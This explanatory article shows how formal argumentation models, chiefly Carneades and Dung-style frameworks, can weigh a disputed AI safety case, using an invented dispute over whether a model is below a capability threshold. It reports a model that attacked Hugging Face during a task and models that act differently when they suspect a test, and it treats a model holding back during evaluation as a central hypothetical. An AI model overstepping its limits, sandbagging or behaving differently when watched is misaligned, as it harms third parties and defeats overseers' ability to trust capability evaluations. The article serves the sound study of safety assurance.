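# Formal argumentation for assessing disputed AI safety cases

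## What a safety case claims and how it comes to be disputed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, railways and aircraft for about sixty years, and companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to adopt them. Formal argumentation is a family of methods from logic and computer science for representing a disagreement as a graph of arguments for and against a statement and computing whether the statement should be accepted. It can be applied when a developer argues that its model is safe enough and a reviewer with much the same evidence disagrees.

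### Where the practice comes from

A fire in the Windscale reactor in 1957 led the British nuclear industry to adopt safety cases in 1965, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The change was part of a wider shift in regulation. The regulator now sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its plant meets it, whereas before, the regulator wrote detailed rules and checked that the plant complied. The reasoning was that the operator knows the plant best and that detailed rules lag behind a technology that changes quickly. British railways and offshore oil producers adopted safety cases after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash and Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988. High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

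*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make decisions. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing.

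Safety cases have a mixed record. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes that verdict and the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that supports their view. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

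### How engineers write the argument down

Both of the common notations for safety cases build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided an everyday argument into six parts. *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein on confidence in safety arguments, gives an example in which the claim a medical device maker wants to establish is that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. The data are the results of a design review that found no ambiguities. The warrant, which links the data to the claim, is the rule that if a review finds no ambiguities, there are none. The backing, which supports the warrant, is that the review followed accepted practice. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail despite this support, and a qualifier, such as "presumably", indicates how firmly the author holds the claim.

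Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents such arguments as diagrams. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, and a circle holds a solution, a reference to a piece of evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions (statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported) and justifications. Lines with solid arrowheads show what supports what, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly. Anyone who draws two goals under a third is claiming that the two, if true, are enough to establish the third.

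Hawkins works through an example safety case for an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to address each of the known hazards, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Three context boxes identify the pump, describe routine use, and define "adequately safe" as every risk being as low as reasonably practicable. A reader who rejects that definition can accept everything else in the diagram and still reject the conclusion.

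The other notation, Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, is simpler and has three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and evidence is a reference to a report or a test result. An author may leave out the argument when the intended audience already understands the step, so the shape of the diagram depends on who will read it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a CAE template for AI that places evidence directly under a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They have a point, since a reviewer would want the step from test results to "no risk" explained.

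The GSN standard acknowledges that drawing an argument does not make it true. Neither notation originally had a symbol for Toulmin's rebuttal, although the 2021 edition of GSN added a way to draw challenges. Goodenough and colleagues focus on reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters. They distinguish three types, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, such as that Tweety is really a bat. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the inference, such as that Tweety belongs to a species of bird that flies but is too young to do so. Engineers have since developed ways to record defeaters in a safety case and track which ones remain unresolved.

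### Thresholds, and two ways to argue about them

Most disputes over AI safety cases concern a threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk. The developer must either show that its model stays below the threshold or put stronger safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

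Doubt about whether a model meets a risk threshold can be enough to stop work on it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model until the computing environment met a stricter security standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

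A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or it can concede the capability and argue that safeguards contain it. The first argument, the "inability argument", holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues describe it as the natural argument for the models of 2024. A low test score supports this argument, so the reviewer asks whether the test showed the most the model can do. The score hardly matters to an argument from safeguards, where the reviewer asks whether a determined user, or the model itself, could get around the monitoring and access controls. If the inability argument fails, the developer can still argue from safeguards, but it needs new evidence to do so.

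Inability arguments also go out of date. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software tools around the model, plus some additional training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case. The sketch also requires the developer to show both that the model is below the threshold and that models below the threshold are safe enough to deploy.

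### AI safety cases in late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both brought safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research programme in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older engineering tradition, doubt that the resulting documents should be called safety cases. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI mostly justify releasing a model that is already finished. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers find the older method hard to follow because engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it.

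OpenAI moved towards safety cases after an incident in July 2026, when one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models, while trying to complete a task. In September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover one stage of training, reinforcement learning, and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run.

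By 18 November the wording was firmer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced "new processes such as safety cases", and that a model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the reviewing stays inside OpenAI and its foundation. Outside pressure has been mild so far, at least from AISI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, AISI judged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, but it offered to help develop best practice and said it did not want to impose requirements.

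### An invented dispute

In an invented dispute, a developer's safety policy sets a threshold that a model reaches if it solves at least half of a set of expert tasks when fully elicited, meaning that testers have drawn out the best performance it is capable of. The developer claims that its model M is below the threshold, and a reviewer disagrees.

- S, the disputed statement: model M is below the threshold.
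- A1, an argument for S: M solved 30% of the set. A1 has an exception, a condition that makes it inapplicable: M held back during the test.
- A2, an argument for S: none of the specialists surveyed thinks that M reaches the threshold.
- B1, an argument against S: an outside team with better tools reached 55% on part of the set.
- D1, an argument for the exception to A1: M often voiced suspicion of being tested.

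In Goodenough's terms, B1 is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that S is false. The exception to A1 is an undercutting defeater because M did score 30%, but if it was holding back, the score is weak evidence of what it can do. Discovering that the grading software had marked correct answers as wrong would be an undermining defeater.

D1 has a basis in fact. A Ukrainian news report of December 2026, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, summarises an OpenAI article on models that notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour to suit what they think the developers expect. But in one OpenAI study, models more prone to this reasoning unexpectedly heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. D1 therefore gives a reason to suspect that M held back, but it falls well short of showing that it did.

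### What the parties can disagree about

The developer and the reviewer may disagree about the facts, the inference from the facts, the meaning of the threshold, the amount of proof required, or who has to supply it. It helps to separate these disagreements because they are resolved in different ways. For example, an experiment can settle a question of fact but not how much proof is enough.

The most familiar disagreements are about facts. The parties may dispute whether the outside team really reached 55% or some of the answers had leaked onto the internet, and whether M held back. They can rerun the test, read the logs or bring in a third team, though even then it may remain uncertain whether a model held back.

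Even if they agree on every number, they can still disagree about what follows. B1 concerns only part of the set, and its force depends on how large that part is. If it is 40% of the tasks, M has shown that it can solve 22% of the whole set (0.55 × 0.40), and it would have to solve about 47% of the remaining tasks to reach half. B1 settles the matter alone only if that part covers at least 91% of the set. The force of A2 likewise depends on how the specialists formed their opinion. If they based it on the 30% score, A2 mostly repeats A1, and treating both as independent support counts the same evidence twice.

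The threshold can be interpreted in different ways. The policy requires M to solve half the tasks but does not specify how many attempts M gets. If M has a 30% chance on every task and each attempt is independent, then with two attempts it solves 51% of the tasks on average (1 − 0.7²), which is over the threshold. If M always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never the others, more attempts make no difference. "Fully elicited" is also ambiguous. The developer may take it to mean using the tools an ordinary user has, while the reviewer may take it to mean using the tools a well-funded attacker could build. More testing will not resolve this, so somebody has to decide what the policy was meant to prevent.

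The parties may also agree on the strength of every argument and still reach opposite verdicts, because they require different amounts of proof. Both might think the arguments for S are somewhat stronger than those against it. The developer considers that sufficient. The reviewer, thinking of the harm if S turns out to be false, wants the arguments for S to be far stronger, or wants every serious argument against it refuted. In formal models of argument, such a requirement is called a proof standard, and Carneades, one of those models, provides several.

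The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody has tried the better tools on the rest of the tasks, because the work is expensive. The gap counts against release if the developer has to show that M is below the threshold, but M can be released despite the gap if the reviewer has to show that it is above. Buhl and colleagues presume a system unsafe, which places the burden on the developer. A company's own policy need not do the same, and the law has its own rules on this.

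## Carneades: the example dispute under four proof standards

Carneades is a formal model, with software built on it, for deciding whether a disputed statement is acceptable given the arguments made so far. It is named after a Greek sceptic who stressed plausible reasoning. Gordon, Prakken and Walton introduced it in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007) with legal disputes in mind, but its definitions apply to any subject. Each statement can have its own proof standard, whereas most earlier models applied one rule to every conclusion. The premises of a single argument can also place the burden of proof on different parties.

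The 2007 version of Carneades only ranked arguments by strength. Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* presents a later version that replaces the ranking with numerical weights and adds proof standards named after those of American courts. The weights make it possible to compute a verdict on the invented dispute over model M.

### Arguments and audiences

An argument in this version consists of premises, exceptions and a conclusion. An argument for a statement is also an argument against its negation. The example dispute is over S, the claim that M is below the threshold. A1 (M's test score) and A2 (the survey) are arguments for S, and B1 (the outside team's result) is an argument against it. D1 (M's suspicion of being tested) supports the exception to A1, which is that M held back.

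An audience consists of a set of assumptions (statements it already takes to be true) and a weight between 0 and 1 for each argument. Gordon and Walton borrowed the idea from value-based argumentation, where an audience is a ranking of values. In court the audience is a judge or jury, and for an AI safety case it might be a company's safety board or a regulator. The definitions include no method for finding the weights. Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, list the account of the audience among the parts of Carneades that need more work.

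An argument counts only if it is applicable, which means that somebody has put it forward, all its premises hold and none of its exceptions holds. A premise holds if the audience assumes it. If the audience assumes neither the premise nor its negation, the premise holds only if it is acceptable, meaning that the arguments about it satisfy its own proof standard. The same test determines whether an exception holds. To evaluate S, one therefore starts with D1 at the far end of the graph, works out whether the exception holds, and checks whether A1 is applicable before turning to S.

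### The four standards

Let *pro* be the largest weight of any applicable argument for a statement, and *con* the largest weight of any applicable argument against it. Brewka and Gordon, in *Carneades and Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, set these to 0 when there is no such argument. The standards are:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one applicable argument for the statement.
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** there is an applicable argument for the statement, and pro > con.
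- **Clear and convincing evidence:** the statement meets preponderance, pro > α, and pro − con > β.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the statement meets clear and convincing evidence, and con < γ.

So α is the minimum strength required of the best supporting argument, β is the margin by which it must outweigh the best opposing argument, and γ is the maximum strength allowed for that opposing argument. Gordon and Walton give no values because they think the rules of each proceeding should set them. Suppose the policy in the dispute sets α at 0.5, β at 0.2 and γ at 0.45.

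Scintilla is so weak that S and its negation can both satisfy it. Under the three lower standards, a strong enough argument for S can outweigh any objection that leaves room for the margin. Under the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard, the ceiling γ means that an objection with a weight of 0.45 blocks S even if the argument for S has a weight of 1. The developer then has to refute the objection or persuade the audience to give it less weight.

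The 2007 paper also defines dialectical validity, a standard that a statement meets if there is an applicable argument for it and none against it. S would fail this standard for any audience that accepts B1's premises, however little weight that audience gives B1.

### Three sets of weights

Suppose everyone assumes the premises of all four arguments, so the only open question before S is whether M held back. The policy requires clear and convincing evidence for that exception.

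| Audience | A1 | A2 | B1 | D1 | Does the exception hold? | Best argument for S | Best argument against S | Highest standard S meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No | 0.8 | 0.4 | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Reviewer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | Scintilla |
| Reviewer, with less weight on D1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No | 0.6 | 0.5 | Preponderance |

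The developer gives D1 a weight of 0.3, which is below α, so the exception fails and A1 still applies. The best argument for S has a weight of 0.8 and the best against it 0.4. S meets all four standards because 0.8 exceeds α, the difference of 0.4 exceeds β, and the opposing argument's weight of 0.4 is below γ.

For the reviewer, D1 has a weight of 0.6. Nobody has argued against the exception, so con is 0, and 0.6 exceeds both α and β. The exception therefore holds, and A1 no longer applies. The remaining arguments are the survey for S, at 0.3, and the outside team's result against it, at 0.5, so S fails preponderance. The negation of S, that M has reached the threshold, meets preponderance but not clear and convincing evidence, because 0.5 does not exceed α. Under clear and convincing evidence, the reviewer can accept neither S nor its negation.

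If the reviewer lowers the weight of D1 to 0.3 and changes nothing else, A1 becomes applicable again. The weights are now 0.6 for S and 0.5 against, which satisfies preponderance of the evidence, but the 0.1 margin is too small for clear and convincing evidence. To meet that standard, the developer would need the reviewer to raise the weight of A1 above 0.7 or lower the weight of B1 below 0.4. Trying the better tools on the rest of the tasks might lower B1's weight enough, but it might also weaken the developer's case.

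These verdicts depend on the numerical weights an audience assigns to the arguments, not just on their ranking. If the reviewer squares all the original weights, the ranking stays the same, but D1 falls from 0.6 to 0.36. That is below α, so the exception no longer holds. A1 becomes applicable again, with 0.36 against 0.25 for B1, and S meets the preponderance standard. An audience therefore needs to give 0.6 a meaning beyond "stronger than 0.5". The 2007 version avoided this problem by using only a ranking. However, a ranking cannot express a minimum strength or a margin, and the 2007 paper left proof beyond reasonable doubt to future research.

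### The exception has a standard of its own

If the policy required only a preponderance of the evidence for the exception, D1 would succeed at any weight above 0, since nothing opposes it. Under the developer's own weights, A1 would then drop out, leaving 0.5 for S and 0.4 against. The highest standard S meets would fall from beyond reasonable doubt to preponderance, even though the weights and the standard for S are unchanged. For the reviewer who gives D1 a weight of 0.3, it would fall from preponderance to scintilla of evidence.

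A safety policy that specifies only how firmly a developer must prove its main claim, S, therefore leaves open the standards for other statements, including exceptions. Applying the strictest standard to every statement in a safety case would make it harder for a reviewer to establish an exception, such as that a test was unreliable, so a company that promised to do this could sound more cautious than it was. A cautious policy would combine a high standard for S with a low one for the exceptions to the arguments that support it.

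The exception also has an all-or-nothing effect. A1 counts in full if the reviewer gives D1 a weight of 0.5, but not at all if the weight is 0.51. Logicians call this behaviour ambiguity-blocking. When the arguments about a statement leave it unsettled, any argument that needs the statement has no effect. Gordon and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this is right. Some argue that a blocked argument should keep some power to interfere with other arguments, as a "zombie", while other researchers find that counterintuitive.

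The switch seems crude for a safety test, because someone who half suspects that M held back would surely trust the score less. The reviewer can allow for this by giving A1 a lower weight from the start, which may be why its weight is 0.6. But the reviewer then has to remember to raise the weight if new evidence removes the suspicion, because Carneades does not adjust it automatically.

### Who has to produce the evidence

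Gordon and Walton distinguish five burdens of proof. The developer meets the burden of claiming by asserting S, and the reviewer meets the burden of questioning by contesting it. If nobody contests S, the audience treats it as conceded. The burden of production is the duty to bring at least a scintilla of evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to satisfy the full proof standard by the time the debate closes. Each party also has a tactical burden, which it assesses by estimating whether it would lose if the debate ended now. Only this burden properly moves back and forth. For example, when the reviewer presents D1, the developer has to judge whether to answer it.

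Gordon and colleagues distribute the burden of production by sorting premises into three types. The party making an argument must always support its ordinary premises. An assumption stands until the other party questions it, after which the party making the argument must support it. An exception does nothing until the other party supplies evidence for it. (An assumption in this sense belongs to an argument, and differs from the things an audience assumes.)

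They illustrate the premise types with arguments from expert opinion, a pattern that fits A2. The ordinary premises are that the specialists are experts in the field and that they hold the stated view. The assumption is that their view rests on evidence, so the reviewer need only ask what they based it on and the developer has to answer. The exception is that the specialists are unreliable, which the reviewer has to show. In general, the burden should fall on the party with better access to the evidence. It is also easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there were none.

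These two considerations conflict when applied to A1. The developer has the model, the logs and the training records, so it has far better access to evidence about whether M held back. This suggests treating "M did not hold back" as an assumption that the developer must defend once the reviewer questions it. But the developer would then have to prove a negative, which might be impossible. The dispute as described follows the second consideration and treats holding back as an exception. If "M did not hold back" were an assumption instead, A1 would fail for both parties as soon as the reviewer questioned it, because the developer has offered no argument that M was doing its best. S would then meet preponderance under the developer's weights and only a scintilla under the reviewer's.

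The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can also fall on different parties. In a California murder trial, the defendant has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. Gordon and colleagues imagine one witness who testifies to seeing the victim attack with a knife and another who testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies have equal weight, the self-defence claim succeeds in a criminal trial and fails in a civil one. They compare this with the case of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal court and then lost a civil case about the same killing.

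### What Prakken and Sartor object to

Prakken helped to create Carneades but later criticised how it handles cases like the murder trial. In Carneades, any statement can have any standard, whoever has to prove it. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, argue that the law first assigns burdens of proof and only then applies a standard to the statement that needs proof. If self-defence is acceptable at the end of a criminal trial, the Carneades definitions imply that the accused has met a burden of persuasion that the law never placed on them.

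Their second complaint is that the user has to redraw the graph halfway through. Self-defence begins as an exception to the argument for punishment. If it remains an exception and the evidence is inconclusive, it fails and the argument for punishment succeeds despite the remaining doubt. To prevent this, once the defendant has produced some evidence, the user has to delete the exception and add "the accused did not act in self-defence" as an ordinary premise. The prosecution then needs a positive argument for that premise and can no longer win by discrediting the defendant's witness, although a real prosecutor can.

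The same problem would arise for A1. Suppose "M did not hold back" became an ordinary premise after the reviewer presented D1, and the developer then showed that M voices the same suspicion in everyday use, where it performs no worse. The finding would badly damage D1, but A1 would still lack an argument for its new premise unless the developer reworked the finding into one.

Prakken and Sartor distinguish default from inverted burdens of persuasion. If a party fails to meet a default burden, its claim is unproven, but if it fails to meet an inverted burden, the opposite of its claim counts as established. In their example, from Italian medical negligence law, the doctor has an inverted burden to show that there was no negligence. If the arguments on each side have a weight of 0.5, the doctor is liable. If the patient instead had a default burden to prove negligence, the same weights would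 leave the matter open.

They build the distinction into the rule for when one argument defeats another. For the reviewer who gives D1 a weight of 0.3, A1 is at 0.6 and B1 is at 0.5. Suppose the required margin is 0.2. If the developer has a default burden of proving S, A1 and B1 defeat each other and the status of M remains undecided. If the burden is inverted, B1 defeats A1 and M counts as having reached the threshold, even though the reviewer finds A1 stronger. This second result is impossible under the original Carneades definitions, because the negation of S would have to meet the proof standard itself.

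This difference matters in practice for AI policies, because a company that cannot show that its model is below a threshold still has to decide what to do with it. OpenAI decided to pause work on Astra because the model *might* meet the Critical threshold, which looks like an inverted burden. Prakken and Sartor describe how a burden on one statement should pass to the statements that support or attack it, but they leave the formal rules to later work.

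### Why only the strongest argument counts

In all these calculations, A2 has no effect as long as A1 is applicable. The developer could add ten more surveys, each with a weight of 0.5, without changing the results. Gordon and Walton chose not to add up the weights of arguments because arguments are rarely independent. For example, A1 and A2 would not be independent if the specialists had relied on M's score.

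With the reviewer's weights and D1 at 0.3, adding the weights of the arguments for S would give 0.9 against 0.5, and S would meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence, which it fails under the actual rule. If the specialists had never seen the score and had worked from their own experiments, the higher total would be a more accurate measure of the support for S.

Henry Prakken formulated three principles that any better rule for combining arguments should respect. First, a combination of arguments can be weaker than its parts. Second, once arguments are combined, they should have no further influence on the conclusion individually. Third, the combination must exclude flawed arguments. Prakken illustrates the first principle with jogging. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but a jogger may find rain on a hot day pleasant. He also imagines two witnesses who tell the same story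 but come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when they are lying, so their agreement makes the story less credible.

Gordon and Walton's solution is for the audience to merge the arguments by hand, replacing A1 and A2 with a single argument that has the premises of both, and to choose a new weight for it. A reviewer who thinks the survey repeats the score might leave the weight at 0.6, while one who thinks it is independent might choose 0.75. A weight of 0.75 exceeds B1's by 0.25, so S would meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence.

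However, the merged argument inherits the exception to A1, so if M held back, the audience loses the survey as well as the test score. To still use the survey in that case, the audience would need a separate argument for each combination of evidence that might survive, and the number of combinations doubles with every new item. Walton and Gordon (2017) discuss an ancient example about telling a rope from a snake, in which evidence builds up step by step. Carneades needed an extension to represent this example.

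### Why the weights are not probabilities

Gordon and Walton reject reading the developer's 0.8 as an 80% chance that M is below the threshold. They also reject proposals to define preponderance as a probability of 0.51 and proof beyond reasonable doubt as, say, 0.81. Their main reason is that using probability theory requires prior and conditional probabilities based on statistics, and people turn to argument because they lack such knowledge. They add that arguments for and against a statement are rarely independent.

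The second reason is weak, because probability theory can handle dependent evidence if someone can specify how the items depend on each other. The first is stronger, since nobody has statistics on how often models like M hold back in tests like this one. But a critic could reply that nobody has statistics for argument weights either. If an audience can use judgement to give D1 a weight of 0.6, it could presumably estimate a probability the same way.

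Because Carneades weights are not probabilities, they cannot show that a model meets a numerical risk target like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. They also cannot go directly into a calculation comparing the expected harm of releasing a model with the expected harm of delaying it.

Gordon and Walton later helped bring probability back in a different role. *Probabilistic Semantics for the Carneades Argument Model Using Bayesian Networks*, by Grabmair, Gordon and Walton, translates an argument graph into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with the probabilities that connect them. In its example, a farmer is accused of burning down his brother's farm. The argument that he had a motive has a weight of 0.6 and rests on two premises, that the brother had stolen a sheep from him and that revenge is a plausible motive. The opposing argument, with a weight of 0.4, appeals to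 family loyalty. A lawyer might estimate an 80% chance that the jury accepts the theft and a 60% chance that it accepts revenge as a plausible motive. The argument from revenge needs both premises and wins whenever it applies, so the probability that the jury accepts that there was a motive is 48%.

That 48% is a forecast about the jury, and it may differ greatly from the probability that the farmer had a motive. A developer could use the same method to predict whether a safety board will accept S. A 95% forecast might mean that the evidence is good or that the board is easily satisfied.

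### Arguments that run in a circle

Carneades does not allow arguments to form a loop, which guarantees that every statement gets exactly one verdict. Two arguments can still contradict each other, because they appear as one for and one against the same statement. The troublesome cases are loops that pass through exceptions, as in Brewka and Gordon's example of a traveller who can afford only one holiday. There is a reason to go to Greece unless the traveller goes to Italy, and a reason to go to Italy unless the traveller goes to Greece.

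Safety cases can contain such loops. Suppose the developer answers D1 with a new argument, D2, that M could not have held back because a model below the threshold is too weak to deceive its testers. D2 relies on S, S relies on A1, and A1 relies on M not having held back, which is what D2 is supposed to show. Under the original definitions, the parties would have to remove one of these links before evaluating anything.

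Later work lifted the ban by connecting Carneades to the field's best-known theory. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed treating arguments as points and defeats as arrows between them, and looking for sets of arguments that do not conflict with each other and that defeat everything that attacks them. Brewka and Gordon translated Carneades into a generalisation of Dung's theory. *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (van Gijzel and Prakken, 2012) then translated it into Dung's own theory, a step the 2007 paper had suggested would be difficult.

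Van Gijzel and Prakken's translation splits each argument into two steps, from the premises to "this argument is applicable" and from there to the conclusion. An exception attacks the first step. An opposing argument attacks the second, but only if the proof standard allows it. With weights of 0.6 for A1 and 0.5 for B1, B1 cannot attack A1 under preponderance. Under clear and convincing evidence it can, because 0.6 is less than 0.5 plus the margin of 0.2. Van Gijzel and Prakken proved that a graph without loops has exactly one solution and that this solution matches the Carneades verdict. In the process they found small mistakes in the 2009 definitions. Because of one mistake, arguments could make a statement acceptable even though the audience assumed the opposite.

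When there are loops, Dung's theory can give several solutions, and the user has to choose how cautious to be. The traveller example has two solutions, Greece and Italy. A credulous user accepts whatever appears in at least one solution, so either destination is acceptable. A sceptical user accepts only what appears in all of them, so neither is.

D2 produces the same pattern when it has a weight of 0.5, the other arguments keep the reviewer's original weights, and the standard for S is preponderance. In one solution M is below the threshold and did its best, and in the other M held back and S fails. Both are consistent, and nothing in the graph favours either. A sceptical reviewer would accept neither S nor the claim that M held back, and would be right to say that D2 adds nothing to the case. The developer needs evidence about M's ability to deceive that does not come from the disputed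 test.

### Weights from a formula

In earlier versions of the model, an audience asserts the weights of arguments. *Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) rebuilds the model so that each type of argument has a weighing function, which calculates an argument's weight from the state of the debate. In the paper's example of buying a car, the function adds up points for the properties that the buyer has established, such as price, speed and safety. If an argument for a Volvo lists its safety as medium and someone proves that it is high, the argument becomes stronger even though one of its premises has failed.

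The new model also allows loops and disputes with more than two possible answers. At most one answer may satisfy the proof standard, which rules out scintilla, since both sides can meet it at once. The model has only one type of premise, and undercutters, which reduce an argument's weight to zero, take over the role of exceptions. The method for handling loops rests on a property that Gordon and Walton conjectured but had not proved, and they also had not proved that the model respects Prakken's three principles. Gordon points out in *COMMA 2016 Proceedings; Formalizing Balancing Arguments* that the published definition of an applicable argument contains a minor error, so the corrected text on his website is the better basis for an implementation.

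For the dispute over M, the parties might agree on a function that weighs arguments from test scores. It could give 0.4 if the tasks represent the real danger, another 0.2 if the testers used good enough tools, and another 0.2 if M did not hold back. The developer thinks all three conditions hold and so gives A1 a weight of 0.8. The reviewer thinks the tools were too weak and gives it 0.6. These are the weights they started with, but now both can see that they differ only on how good the tools must be for M to count as "fully elicited". If the reviewer also concludes that M held back, A1's weight falls to 0.4 rather than to zero. If the parties think that holding back makes a test worthless, they can treat it as an undercutter instead and get the earlier result.

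Another advantage is that the parties can choose the weighing function before anyone runs the test, when neither knows whom it will favour. They would still have to agree on the 0.4 and on each 0.2. Gordon and Walton require every weighing function to give an undercut argument a weight of zero, but they leave open what else makes a function reasonable.

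## Value-based argumentation: audiences that rank values differently

In Carneades, an audience gives each argument a weight without having to explain it. Value-based argumentation, an extension of Dung's theory of attacks between arguments, explains an argument's force by how highly the audience ranks the value it promotes, such as public safety or economic growth. People who agree on what the arguments are can still reach opposite conclusions if they rank the values differently. The method identifies which differences in ranking affect the verdict.

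### Dung's framework

Dung's abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, without representing their content. In the dispute over model M, A1 (M's 30% test score) and A2 (the survey of specialists) support S, the claim that M is below the threshold. B1 (the outside team's 55%) supports the opposite, so it attacks A1 and A2, and both attack it. D1 (M's suspicion of being tested) attacks A1, and nothing attacks D1.

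A set of arguments, such as A1 and A2, is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A conflict-free set is admissible if it also defends itself, meaning that whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A1 and A2 do not form an admissible set because neither attacks D1.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The dispute has two, {D1, A2} and {D1, B1}. The grounded extension is more sceptical. To find it, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats with the rest. Here one accepts D1 and discards A1, then stops because A2 and B1 attack each other. The grounded extension therefore contains only D1.

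S therefore remains open. One preferred extension supports it, the other opposes it, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them. Trevor Bench-Capon tried to supply such a reason in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003).

### From Perelman to a definition

Bench-Capon took the idea of an audience from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who developed it with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in *The New Rhetoric*. Perelman held that people oppose each other over a decision because they disagree about which ends to pursue, what their values mean and how to interpret the facts, not because they have committed "some error of logic or calculation". In a debate over taxes, both sides may agree that higher taxes would increase equality, that lower taxes would encourage enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, but disagree about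 which matters more.

In Bench-Capon's framework, every argument promotes one value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so it succeeds when the two arguments promote the same value or the audience has not ranked their values against each other. One then deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's definitions to what remains.

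An audience that ranks all the values usually has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension. Dung's theory can give several preferred extensions only if some attacks form a loop. If a loop contains at least two values, somewhere in it an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the loop.

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one audience does. "Objective" here means only that acceptance does not depend on how an audience ranks the values.

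Bench-Capon's main example is a moral puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. One argument, based on the value of life, is that Hal may do this to survive. An argument based on property attacks it on the grounds that he has infringed Carla's rights. A second argument based on property attacks that one on the grounds that he has not infringed her rights if he compensates her. Another argument based on life attacks the demand for compensation, because nobody should die for being too poor to pay.

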